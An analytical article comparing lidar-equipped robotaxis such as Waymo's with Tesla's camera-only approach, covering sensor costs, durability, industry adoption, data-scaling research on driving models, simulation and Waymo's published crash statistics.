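Robotaxi lidars have to cover every direction around the car, often at long range, and work without a human ready to take over. Waymo designs its own and doesn't publish what they cost, so the best available figure is for the whole sensor set. Contrary Research's *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate* (2025) repeats a 2024 estimate of $12,700 for the 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars on Waymo's fifth-generation car, compared with $400 for Tesla's cameras. By that estimate, even if the cameras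 and radars had cost nothing, the lidars would have averaged $2,540 each.

Waymo's sixth-generation sensor set should be cheaper. It has fewer sensors, and Waymo credits some of the saving to the cheap lidars now appearing in consumer cars. The company has not given a price for the new set.

### The parts nobody puts in the price list

Fitting and replacing a $200 lidar can cost more than the sensor itself, because it needs a mount, wiring, a power supply, a clean window and a place in the bodywork. A unit on the roof adds a bump that some buyers dislike. A unit behind the windshield needs glass that lets infrared light through, and one in a bumper will be among the first parts to break in a parking accident.

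Lidar adds little to a car's data load or electricity cost. A lidar that returns a million points a second, at 16 bytes a point, produces 16 megabytes a second. A 17-megapixel camera recording 12 bits per pixel at 30 frames a second produces about 765 megabytes a second. If four lidars draw 15 watts each and the car averages 15 miles per hour, they use four watt-hours a mile, which costs less than a tenth of a cent.

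Karpathy's 2022 case against extra sensors was mostly about engineers' time. As Templeton summarised it in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, each sensor adds risks in the supply chain and on the production line. Suppliers change or discontinue parts, and the software then has to change too. Every sensor also needs calibration, and its data add what Karpathy called bloat to the code and data pipelines. He linked this to Musk's rule that "the best part is no part", and predicted that other companies would drop these sensors in time.

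Waymo's experience suggests that changing lidars takes substantial work but is manageable. It announced its sixth-generation hardware in August 2024 and began driverless operation with it about 18 months later, in February 2026. Waymo expected to reach that point in about half the time the previous generation had taken, because it could reuse recordings and software from older cars. The cameras, radars and vehicle also changed, so the lidars accounted for only part of the work.

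A camera-only company also faces such changes. Tesla now has to support cars with two generations of cameras. Removing parts can also create work. When Tesla stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors in 2022, its new cars temporarily lost parking assistance and several other features because the camera software that would replace the sensors wasn't ready.

Templeton replied to Karpathy that a simpler system isn't really simpler if it doesn't work. That argument was strong in 2022, when Tesla had no driverless cars, but it is weaker now that Tesla runs a small camera-only robotaxi service. Templeton also thought it unwise to bet on digital technology staying expensive, and the price of lidar has since fallen.

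### Cost per mile for two buyers

Carmakers and taxi operators can reach opposite decisions about the same sensor, partly because of markup. Templeton estimated that every part adds two to five times its cost to a car's list price, so a $200 lidar adds $400 to $1,000. The table spreads that increase over an assumed 150,000 miles of private driving, and the cost of Waymo's fifth-generation sensors over an assumed 300,000 miles.

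| | Robotaxi operator | Private buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | full sensor set | one forward lidar |
| Cost to the buyer | $12,700 | $400 to $1,000 |
| Miles driven | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per mile | 4.2 cents | 0.3 to 0.7 cents |

If the sixth-generation set costs $10,000, the operator's figure falls to about 3 cents a mile. If the car wears out after 100,000 miles, the fifth-generation set costs nearly 13 cents a mile.

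Private buyers pay less per mile but may be harder to persuade, because they pay the extra $1,000 upfront and in most cars it buys driver assistance that they still have to supervise. A robotaxi's full sensor set would be too expensive for most of them, since the same markup would add $25,400 to $63,500 to the price of the car.

A taxi operator can weigh the cost of the sensors against a driver's wages. Suppose a driver costs $20 an hour and the taxi covers 15 miles an hour. The driver costs $1.33 a mile, about 30 times as much as the sensors. Waymo's fifth-generation sensor set cost about $12,300 more than Tesla's cameras. If the taxi works ten hours a day, the operator saves that much in wages in about two months, so lidar pays for itself if it brings driverless operation forward by even three months. Levinson told Templeton something similar about Zoox's robotaxi, which will work long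 hours and earn good fares.

A carmaker has to buy the sensor for every car, including those whose owners never pay for self-driving software. In 2019 Tesla sold about 370,000 cars and made a loss. At $4,000 to $7,500 per lidar, fitting one to every car would have cost between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion, which was a very good reason to do without lidar. Cost is a much weaker reason now, because Tesla sells roughly 1.6 million cars a year and putting a $200 lidar in each would cost it about $320 million annually.

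Tesla has another reason to stay with cameras. It has sold self-driving packages for cars already on the road, and as Templeton noted, it wants its system to work on them with minor retrofits at most. If Tesla decided lidar was necessary, those customers would be left with cars that can't do what they paid for.

The Cybercab is a robotaxi, however, so its sensor costs should be calculated per mile, as for other operators. Musk has said that running a Cybercab should eventually cost about 20 cents a mile, so a few cents matter more to Tesla than to a company that still compares itself with human taxi drivers. Waymo's fifth-generation sensors would add about a fifth to the Cybercab's running cost, or about $12 billion across a million cars that each last 300,000 miles. But Tesla would not have to pay 2024 prices for a fleet built years later, and a set of four mass-market lidars would cost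 about $800, or 0.3 cents a mile.

### Wear, heat and alignment

A robotaxi covering 300,000 miles at an average of 15 miles per hour runs for 20,000 hours, while a private car covering 150,000 miles at 30 miles per hour runs for 5,000. A lidar that spins ten times a second would turn 720 million times in the robotaxi and 180 million times in the private car, and all that turning wears bearings and motors.

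Many car lidars steer the beam with a small moving mirror instead of spinning the whole unit. Solid-state designs have no moving parts. They switch groups of tiny lasers and detectors on and off electronically, so they have no bearing to wear out and less for vibration to shake loose. But they work best at short range because, without a mirror to concentrate the laser on one part of the view at a time, they have to spread their light more widely. RoboSense began shipping its second-generation solid-state lidar in the third quarter of 2026, mainly for robots, and describes it as highly reliable.

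Cheap lidars make wear less of a financial problem. Suppose a robotaxi carries four mass-market lidars, each lasts only 5,000 hours, and a replacement costs $400 with labour. The operator would replace each one three times, for a total of $4,800, or 1.6 cents a mile. A gradual loss of laser power is more dangerous than an outright failure because it is harder to notice. The lidar still returns a normal-looking point cloud at close range while becoming less able to detect distant, dark objects.

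Heat affects both lidar and cameras. Lidar's laser diodes produce less light and age faster when they are hot. In a camera, each pixel builds up a false signal even in the dark. This signal doubles with roughly every seven degrees Celsius of warming, so it is about 50 times as strong at 65 degrees as at 25. Waymo advertises the thermal stability of its newest camera, which suggests that heat was a problem worth solving. Sand and stones also scratch both camera lenses and lidar windows, and sunlight can turn plastic covers hazy.

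Knocks and vibration can turn a sensor slightly in its mount. If a lidar rotates by 0.3 degrees, its points shift sideways by about half a metre at 100 metres, which is the width of a pedestrian and enough to spoil the match with the camera image. The software can often detect and correct this by checking whether edges in the point cloud line up with edges in the image. A camera-only car has the same problem when its cameras turn relative to one another, but it has no lidar to check them against.

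More sensors also mean more breakdowns. Suppose each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours on average. Over 20,000 hours, the 23 cameras, lidars and radars on a sixth-generation Waymo would have an average of 4.6 failures, while eight cameras would have 1.6. This supports Karpathy's complaint about complexity, but the four lidars account for only 0.8 of the 4.6 failures. The extra sensors also make it more likely that the car can finish its trip after one fails.

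Cleaning is a running cost for any car without a driver to wipe its sensors. Waymo wrote that its cars spend long periods outdoors without manual attention, so it protects every sensor against things like insects and ice, and can change the cleaning equipment to suit the climate. A camera-only robotaxi also needs cleaning nozzles, but fewer of them.

Waymo's announcements of its sixth-generation system give no rated lifetimes, failure rates or repair costs, although its fleet has driven far enough for the company to know them. Without these figures from both Waymo and Tesla, the calculations above can show which costs would matter, but not which design is cheaper to maintain.

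### Can a lidar damage a camera?

Lidar can also damage other people's equipment. At the CES trade show in January 2019, a visitor photographed a lidar made by the American company AEye and found permanent spots on his camera's sensor. In May 2025, a phone video of a Volvo EX90 showed coloured dots appearing as the camera zoomed in on the car's roof lidar. Both lidars used 1,550-nanometre light. The watery front of the eye absorbs this light before it reaches the retina, so safety rules allow about 40 times as much power as at the more common 905 nanometres. But a camera's glass lens lets the light through and focuses it on the sensor.

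Most mass-market lidars use a wavelength of about 905 nanometres, where eye-safety limits have to protect the retina from focused light. A wide-angle car camera also collects much less light than a wide-open pupil. An eye-safe lidar at this wavelength is therefore unlikely to damage a passing Tesla's cameras, though a large zoom lens close to the beam is at more risk. Waymo's cars carry both lidars and cameras and spend much of their time near other Waymos, so if their beams regularly ruined cameras, the company would have had to solve the problem early.

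### Has everyone dumped lidar?

"They're all going to dump lidar," Musk predicted in 2019. More than seven years later, the best evidence for his prediction is XPeng, a Chinese electric carmaker that had sold cars with lidar since 2021, began leaving it out of new models in late 2024, and has since designed a robotaxi without it. KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* also named Baidu as a company moving away from lidar, but Contrary Research lists Baidu among the robotaxi developers that use it.

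Volvo also dropped lidar, but it blamed its supplier and didn't claim that cameras had made the sensor unnecessary. It had made a lidar from the American company Luminar standard on its EX90, and stopped in November 2025, saying Luminar had failed to meet its contract. Luminar filed for bankruptcy the next month, and a rival bought its lidar business for $33 million. The episode supports Karpathy's warning about supply chains, since Volvo had shaped the car's roof around a part that its supplier then couldn't deliver.

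Luminar's lidars cost $500 to $1,000 in 2023, while it was competing with companies whose prices were falling toward $200. Its failure is therefore better evidence of competition among lidar makers than of weak demand for lidar. But American carmakers may not be able to count on Chinese prices, because the US Defense Department lists the lidar maker Hesai as a Chinese military company, a label Hesai disputes.

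Mobileye announced in September 2024 that it would stop developing its own lidar, an advanced design that measures speed as well as distance. It decided it no longer needed the design, partly because its cameras and radar had improved and partly because ordinary lidars from other companies had become much cheaper. It still planned to use lidar in its driverless system and now buys the sensors from suppliers.

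Other companies have moved towards lidar. Rivian, an American electric car maker that had relied on cameras and radar, announced in December 2025 that it would add a lidar to its R2 model from late 2026. Hesai (2025) reported that its two largest driver-assistance customers would fit lidar to all their 2026 models. Li Auto, a Hesai customer, has since offered up to four lidars on its mid-priced L6. Recent orders have come from Volkswagen's joint ventures in China and a Toyota joint venture. Gasgoo's *Hesai Robot Power Module Shipments Exceed 35,000 Sets* (2026) describes others from Cadillac and from Wuling, which makes inexpensive cars in large numbers. RoboSense had orders for 186 vehicle models by June 2026, 81 of them already in production.

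The shipments show the same trend. Hesai delivered about 456,000 lidars for driver assistance in 2024, 1.38 million in 2025 and 1.48 million in the first nine months of 2026. Growth has been uneven. Simply Wall St reported that RoboSense's driver-assistance revenue fell 17.9% in an earlier period, when two large carmakers cut or paused installations, but its unit sales to carmakers almost doubled in the first half of 2026. Hesai's third-quarter revenue was below its own forecast, and its finance chief attributed the shortfall to carmakers lowering their sales targets for the year.

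Robotaxi developers have been the most consistent buyers of lidar, and Waymo, Zoox, Baidu and Pony.ai all still use it. Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) cites the research firm Yole's estimate that Hesai had 62% of the robotaxi lidar market in 2025.

Musk's prediction has so far failed, but David Li overstated the case for lidar when he told KrASIA that "the industry has already reached its conclusion". Hesai and RoboSense together sold about 1.28 million lidars for driver assistance in the first half of 2026. The world makes about 45 million vehicles in half a year, so even with one lidar per car, those sales would cover less than 3% of them. Huawei and other suppliers add to the total, but most new cars still have no lidar. Nearly all the cars that do have it also have a human driver, and their makers may have chosen it to improve emergency braking or because buyers in China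 have come to expect it. Their orders show that lidar is now cheap enough to be worth adding to a car with a driver, but not that a driverless car needs it.

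## Is more camera data worth more than better sensors?

Cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to fit them to every car it sells, so its customers record far more driving than any robotaxi company can. Supporters of cameras think this extra data is worth more than lidar. They argue that self-driving cars now fail mostly in rare situations, which a network learns to handle from examples. The company with the most cameras on the road collects those examples soonest, so its cars should improve fastest, even if each one measures less than a car with lidar.

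Karpathy made this argument in 2019, saying that a neural network needs plentiful, varied and real training data and that Tesla's fleet supplies all three. In January 2026, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving takes roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*. Electrek noted that he had earlier suggested 6 billion would be enough. Tesla's customers had passed 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by May, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026), but Tesla did not release an unsupervised version for their cars at that point.

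### Counting rare events

Suppose a trailer comes loose from the car ahead once in every 10 million miles. A million cars each driving 30 miles a day cover 30 million miles and encounter this three times a day. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis each driving 200 miles a day covers 600,000 miles and encounters it about once every 17 days.

| Event happens once in | A million customers' cars meet it | 3,000 robotaxis meet it |
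|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 30 times a day | every 1.7 days |
| 10 million miles | 3 times a day | every 17 days |
| 100 million miles | every 3.3 days | every 5.5 months |
| 1 billion miles | every 33 days | every 4.6 years |

The real fleets are close to these figures. Tesla North put Full Self-Driving use at 28.8 million miles a day in May 2026, and Lambert wrote in August that Waymo drives 380,000 miles a day, a ratio of about 76 to 1. Only 38% of Tesla's miles were on city streets, where robotaxis do most of their driving, so the ratio for city driving is closer to 28 to 1.

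The advantage matters most when a network needs many examples. If it needs 1,000 examples of the loose trailer, the million cars collect them in 11 months and the robotaxis in 46 years. If ten are enough, the robotaxis collect them in five and a half months.

Robotaxi companies encounter many events that seem rare to an individual driver. Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke said in an interview, quoted in Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, that events a person experiences once in a lifetime happen to Waymo every week or month. They probably happen more often now. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo has driven 270 million miles without a driver, which the company equates to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. At 380,000 miles a day, its fleet drives another lifetime every two or three days.

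### Tesla's data engine

Karpathy called Tesla's method for learning from its fleet the "data engine". It is a loop:

1. A car flags a likely failure, for instance because the network is unsure or the driver takes over.
2. Engineers ask the fleet for similar cases, and software in customers' cars looks for them and sends back clips.
3. People or software label the clips with the correct answer.
4. Engineers retrain the network with the new clips included.
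5. Tesla installs the new network in customers' cars in shadow mode, in which it makes predictions but doesn't control anything, and the cars report its mistakes.
6. Once the mistakes are rare enough, Tesla lets the network influence the driving, and the loop starts again.

In 2019 Karpathy described how Tesla had used this loop to detect cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves in front of the Tesla. Engineers had the fleet send clips of these lane changes. Since each clip ended with the cut-in, software could label an earlier frame as, for example, 1.3 seconds before a cut-in. Tesla could collect about half a million such images without paying anyone to label them.

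The trained network then ran in shadow mode. In one clip, it predicted that a car drifting towards the lane line would cut in, but the car stayed in its lane. The fleet sent back false alarms like this one, along with cut-ins that the network had missed. Tesla retrained the network on both, repeated the process a few times, and switched the detector on around January 2019.

Shadow mode lets Tesla test software on real roads without putting anyone at risk. But because the network doesn't control the car, the test can't show how other drivers would respond to its decisions, or whether a small steering error would grow into a large one.

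### How much of the driving becomes training data?

Tesla used the data engine again when it replaced radar with cameras in 2021. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reported that the team repeated the loop seven times and built a training set of one million ten-second videos with six billion labeled objects. The videos total about 2,800 hours of driving, or 83,000 miles at 30 miles per hour. A million cars each driving 30 miles a day cover that distance in four minutes.

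Tesla therefore used its fleet more to search for examples than to collect data in bulk. Uploading and storing everything would be impractical. The million videos took up 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes each. At 20 megabits a second over a home connection, one video would take ten minutes to upload, and an hour of driving would take 60 hours. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI team, says the fleet produces 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati. In a talk transcribed in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he said this was more than Tesla could ever store.

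The value of the fleet then depends on the triggers, the rules that determine which moments a car saves. Tesla's team wrote more than 200 triggers over four months in 2021. They covered situations such as entering a tunnel and signs of error such as conflicting outputs from two cameras. When a listener asked whether software could invent the triggers, Karpathy replied that this was very hard, because a person first has to realise that tunnels are a problem.

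If the cameras miss a grey kitten on a dark road and the driver doesn't notice it either, nothing triggers the car to save a clip. A second kind of sensor can expose such errors. In 2021, one of Tesla's triggers was a mismatch between the cameras and the radar, but cars built without radar can't use it. A car with lidar can compare lidar and camera results throughout every trip, and save a clip whenever the lidar detects something solid on a road that the camera software has identified as clear.

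Waymo runs a similar loop, which it calls a data flywheel. An AI system called the Critic searches recordings for poor driving, and riders and local residents report problems. Software labels the relevant data, engineers retrain the models, and Waymo tests the result in simulation before a safety review. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can copy recordings at its depots instead of relying on customers' internet connections.

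### How driving models improve with data

Researchers have measured how fast driving models improve as their training data grow. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model on up to four million examples of human driving, recorded by cars with seven cameras and a lidar. They measured how far the model's planned path was from the path the driver took. The error followed a power law:

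error = 0.683 × *X*^(−0.188)

*X* is the number of examples. Doubling the data lowers the error by 12%, so halving the error takes 40 times as much data. When the model drove in a simulator, its safety score rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

Choosing the data worked much better than collecting more of it. Zheng and colleagues picked two situations that the model handled badly and increased the number of examples of each, while keeping the total at two million. Doubling the examples cut errors in those situations by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling them cut errors by 23% to 33%. According to the formula, quadrupling the whole data set would lower the average error by 23%, so a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen clips reduced errors in these situations as much as millions of ordinary clips might have.

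Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a limit that more data could not overcome. They trained a model with one forward camera on 16 to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings and measured the error in its planned position three seconds ahead. If the error at 16 hours counts as 1, their fitted curve is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × *h*^(−0.396)

where *h* is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours it gives 0.581. The first term doesn't shrink as data grow, so even unlimited recordings would lower the error by only about another 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 1% improvement would take 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000, and a 5% improvement 273,000. Tesla's customers drive 273,000 hours' worth of miles in about seven hours, if they average 30 miles per hour. Collecting the data would be easy for Tesla, but the gain would still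 be only 5%.

Part of the limit came from the model's small size. A version with a larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. But in a simulator, on two highway routes with little traffic, the distance the car covered before leaving the road stopped improving after only 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. Models trained only to copy people have this problem because small errors take the car into positions the human drivers were never in, so the recordings don't show how to recover.

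Waymo's results were more encouraging. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on up to 5.6 million miles of driving. Failures in simulation kept falling as they increased the computing power, *C*, although prediction error again approached a floor:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞

In this formula, *b* is negative and *L*∞ is the error that remains however large *C* becomes. With ten times the computing power, the best choice was a model about four times as large, trained on nearly three times as many examples. The models received a list of objects and their positions, not camera images. Baniodeh and colleagues suspected that this limited description of the scene, the limited amount of data and the overlap between examples all contributed to the remaining error.

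For smaller models, the benefit of more training data can level off very early. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a model copying human drivers stopped improving much after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. A model that learned by trial and error in a simulator collided far less often after training on at most 10,000 scenes. In near-collisions, the internal predictions of even the models with the most training identified the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected those predictions, the models planned safer paths.

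Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, used diminishing returns to decide which data to add. They divided recordings into groups, such as curvy suburban roads in Pittsburgh and dense traffic in Las Vegas, and fitted a curve to the gain from *n* clips of each:

gain = *a*(1 − e^(−*n*/*τ*))

After training on *τ* clips from a group, a model has gained 63% of the improvement possible from that group, and after 3*τ* it has gained 95%. The team matched the results of the full data set with 42% fewer clips by always adding clips from the group with the most improvement remaining.

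Together these studies support a narrower version of Tesla's argument. More ordinary miles soon stop helping much, but more examples of a rare situation help a great deal, and a large fleet is the best place to find them. But in CEO Interviews' *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy says the first version Tesla released in China had no Chinese training data and still coped with narrow mountain roads. If a model can generalise that well, one trained on data from a smaller fleet may also be able to handle places and situations the fleet has never recorded.

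The power law also affects how long the remaining work will take. Karpathy said in October 2025 that each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, whereas Dolgov says each takes ten times as much as the one before. Cutting path error by a factor of ten would take about 200,000 times as much data, based on Zheng and colleagues' exponent. Path error isn't the same as the crash rate, but a company can't gain many nines just by recording more ordinary driving. If Karpathy is right, most of the work has to go into finding the right examples and improving the models.

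### Trading a sensor for data

Naumann and colleagues also tested whether more cameras would help. With 512 hours of data, adding left and right cameras to the front one made almost no difference to lane keeping, but it lowered errors in lane changes and turns by 4% to 5%. By their fitted curve for lane changes, the model with one camera would need 1,400 to 2,000 hours of data, roughly three to four times as much, to improve by the same amount.

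A sensor can be worth even more data when the data set is already large. If the side cameras still lowered errors by 4% at 8,192 hours, matching them without the extra cameras would take about 40 times as much data, because the curve is almost flat there. This is an extrapolation, since the team didn't test three cameras on that much data. It also covers only cameras, and measuring how much data a lidar is worth would require the same curves with and without one.

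Multi-sensor cars also record more per mile. At 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second, eight 5-megapixel cameras produce 1.8 gigabytes a second. If all 13 cameras on Waymo's newest car have 17 megapixels, they produce about 9.9 gigabytes a second, more than five times as much. Four lidars that each return a million points a second would add only 0.06 gigabytes a second.

But bytes are a poor measure of information. Lidar produces less than 1% of the Waymo car's data, but that includes the distance to a stopped truck 150 metres away, accurate to a few centimetres. Even after training on a billion more clips, Tesla's network would still have to estimate that distance from a few pixels. More data bring the error closer to a minimum, which a better sensor can lower. The scaling studies show that such minimums exist, but not how much of the minimum error comes from the sensors.

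A network can also learn more from the clips it already has. Elluswamy says that 30 seconds of input to Tesla's network amounts to about two billion tokens, the small pieces a network divides its data into, while the output is roughly two tokens, for steering and acceleration. A human driver's actions therefore provide very little guidance about which inputs mattered. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) also trains the network to predict what the scene will look like next, so the video itself provides the labels. This makes each recorded mile more useful, with or without lidar.

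### Supervised and driverless miles

Waymo says that nothing can replace driverless miles, because they expose situations that a human supervisor would smooth over without noticing. Which company has more useful experience then depends on which miles count:

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles supervised by customers | 14 billion | none |
| Driverless miles | 1 million | 270 million |

Tesla's figures, from late August and early September 2026, come from Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* and *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy*. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, so it isn't an ideal source, but both totals are plausible given what Tesla reported earlier in the year.

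If a supervised mile provides more than about 2% as much useful experience as a driverless one, Tesla's fleet has provided more in total than Waymo's. That threshold is easy to meet for ordinary skills such as merging or passing a cyclist, where it makes little difference whether someone is sitting behind the wheel.

For other skills, *q* may be close to zero. When a supervised car can't handle a situation, its driver takes over, so the car never has to end the trip safely on its own. Its recordings also can't show how a police officer reacts to an empty driver's seat. And when a driver takes over before a possible collision, the recording shows that the driver was worried, but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

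Waymo's own research shows that not all training requires driverless miles. Baniodeh and colleagues trained their models only on miles driven by Waymo's safety drivers, excluding automated driving to keep the quality high. They also found that a model can learn from the other road users a car observes. Ten miles of observing other vehicles helped a model as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver, although all the recordings came from Waymo's cars.

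Waymo's claim is more convincing about the last stage of development than about the first. It is also convenient for the company because, as Axios pointed out, the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a developer with a long head start.

### Can simulation replace rare encounters?

A good simulator would reduce the advantage of a large fleet, since a company could create rare events instead of waiting for them. Tesla used simulation heavily, but in 2019 Musk compared it to grading your own homework, and Karpathy said that nothing could replace real data for training, because appearance, physics and the way people respond to one another were hard to simulate.

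Tesla now relies much more on simulation. Elluswamy described a network that takes past video and a driving action and generates what all eight cameras would record next. It trains on the same fleet recordings as the driving network, but the driving in them doesn't have to be good. Tesla uses it to replay old failures. In one, the car came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver took over. In the simulated version, newer software gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also alter a recording, such as by making a car in the next lane cut in.

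Waymo says its cars drive tens of billions of miles in simulation, compared with millions a week on roads. The company requires the simulated traffic to react to the car. If the other vehicles only repeated their recorded movements, braking for an aggressive driver would have no effect on what that driver did next.

Training in simulation also deals with a weakness of imitation. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a common approach in which a network first copies good human drivers, then practises by trial and error on rare cases from the fleet and on artificial ones. The second stage is needed because people seldom demonstrate how to escape a dangerous situation.

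Current models have much to learn from such practice. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tested two versions of a driving model called Alpamayo in simulated rare events involving work zones, cyclists, unusual vehicles and complex intersections. One version collided in 59% of the events and the other in 61%. These figures are rough, since rates of exactly 33.3% and 100% in some categories suggest that the test included only a few events of each kind.

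Simulation can turn one recorded cut-in into thousands, which most helps companies with small fleets. But engineers have to know about an event before they can simulate it, and Karpathy didn't know about trucks stacked on trucks until Tesla's customers drove past them.

### Could a large fleet carry lidar too?

In the October 2025 interview, quoted by Strange Cosmos, Karpathy said that Waymo got an early start by packing so many sensors onto its cars, but that Tesla had the "more scalable" strategy. He said Waymo had few cars because they weren't yet economical. But he added that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system and that the contest was still undecided.

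Much of his earlier argument about scalability concerned maps. In 2021 he said that building detailed lidar maps of every road and keeping them up to date was "unscalable". That is a reason not to depend on such maps, but a car can also use lidar without one to measure what is around it.

The rest of the case depended on price. When a lidar cost thousands of dollars, a company had to choose between a few cars with lidar and many without. At about $200, it can put lidar on many cars. Li Auto, the Chinese carmaker that worked with Zheng and colleagues, shows that ordinary driving data can include lidar. Hesai alone delivered 1.38 million lidars for driver assistance in 2025. If each went on a different car driving 30 miles a day, those cars would together meet the once-in-10-million-miles event about four times a day. But the lidars went to several carmakers, and no single company collects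 data from all the cars.

Tesla could learn from lidar by putting it on only some of its cars. Fitting a sensor to 1% of the roughly 1.6 million cars it sells each year would cost about $3.2 million, plus installation. Those 16,000 cars would drive 480,000 miles a day, more than Waymo's whole fleet did in August. Tesla could use them to find objects that its cameras miss, then search the rest of its fleet for similar scenes.

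Driving with lidar would be a bigger change for Tesla than using it to collect data. Tesla's billions of miles of driving data come from cars without lidar, so a network that used both cameras and lidar would need new recordings to learn how to combine them. But if Tesla fitted lidar to every new car, the cars it sold in a year would drive 48 million miles a day with both sensors. The size of its fleet was a good reason to leave out an expensive sensor, but it would now let Tesla collect lidar data faster than any robotaxi company.

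## What do the road records show?

Waymo's cars, which have lidar, crash far less often than human drivers in the same cities. Tesla's robotaxis, which don't have lidar, have driven less than 1% as many miles without a supervisor on board. That is too few to show how often they would seriously injure someone. A longer Tesla record alone wouldn't show what lidar contributes, because the two fleets differ in many other ways.

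In August 2026, Carscoops compared Waymo's 220 million driverless miles with Tesla's 380,000. The Waymo figure covered only the miles driven through the end of March. Waymo had reached 271 million by the end of June, and Tesla had reached nearly two million by the end of September.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. It counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires and human drivers' crashes from police records. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deployed.

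| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact. People drive billions of miles in these cities, so chance should have little effect on the human rates, but the intervals don't account for any bias in those rates.

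Waymo's most impressive figure, a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, depends on only three crashes. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the US average of about one death per 80 million miles, there would be three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so a single fatal crash could change the result a great deal.

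The reductions also depend on the benchmark for each city. Waymo's injury rate varies little, from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, which mostly explains why Waymo reports a 71% reduction in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. But the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. If San Francisco's were twice as high as it should be, the reduction there would still be 80%.

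The types of crash give some idea of where the improvement comes from:

| Injury crashes by type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersection crashes account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. People cause many of these by running a red light or misjudging a gap, and a car that obeys signals and waits for a bigger gap avoids them whichever sensors it has. Avoiding single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a parked car or a tree, seems to depend more on perception, but human drivers often have these crashes because they are drunk, asleep or speeding, so lidar can't explain all of that reduction either.

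Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a robotaxi can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

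Waymo's results have also held up as its fleet has grown. A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, covered the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's summary reports reductions over those miles of 96% in injury crashes at intersections and 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians. The reductions are almost the same over the 271 million miles driven so far.

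### Independent checks

Waymo chose the methods behind these figures, though it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The most important outside check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports, crashes on private property, and crashes in which the automation was off. It judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining crashes to the police. The share was low because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage.

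Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between 60% and 76%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

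The 68% is lower than Waymo's headline figures mainly because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%.

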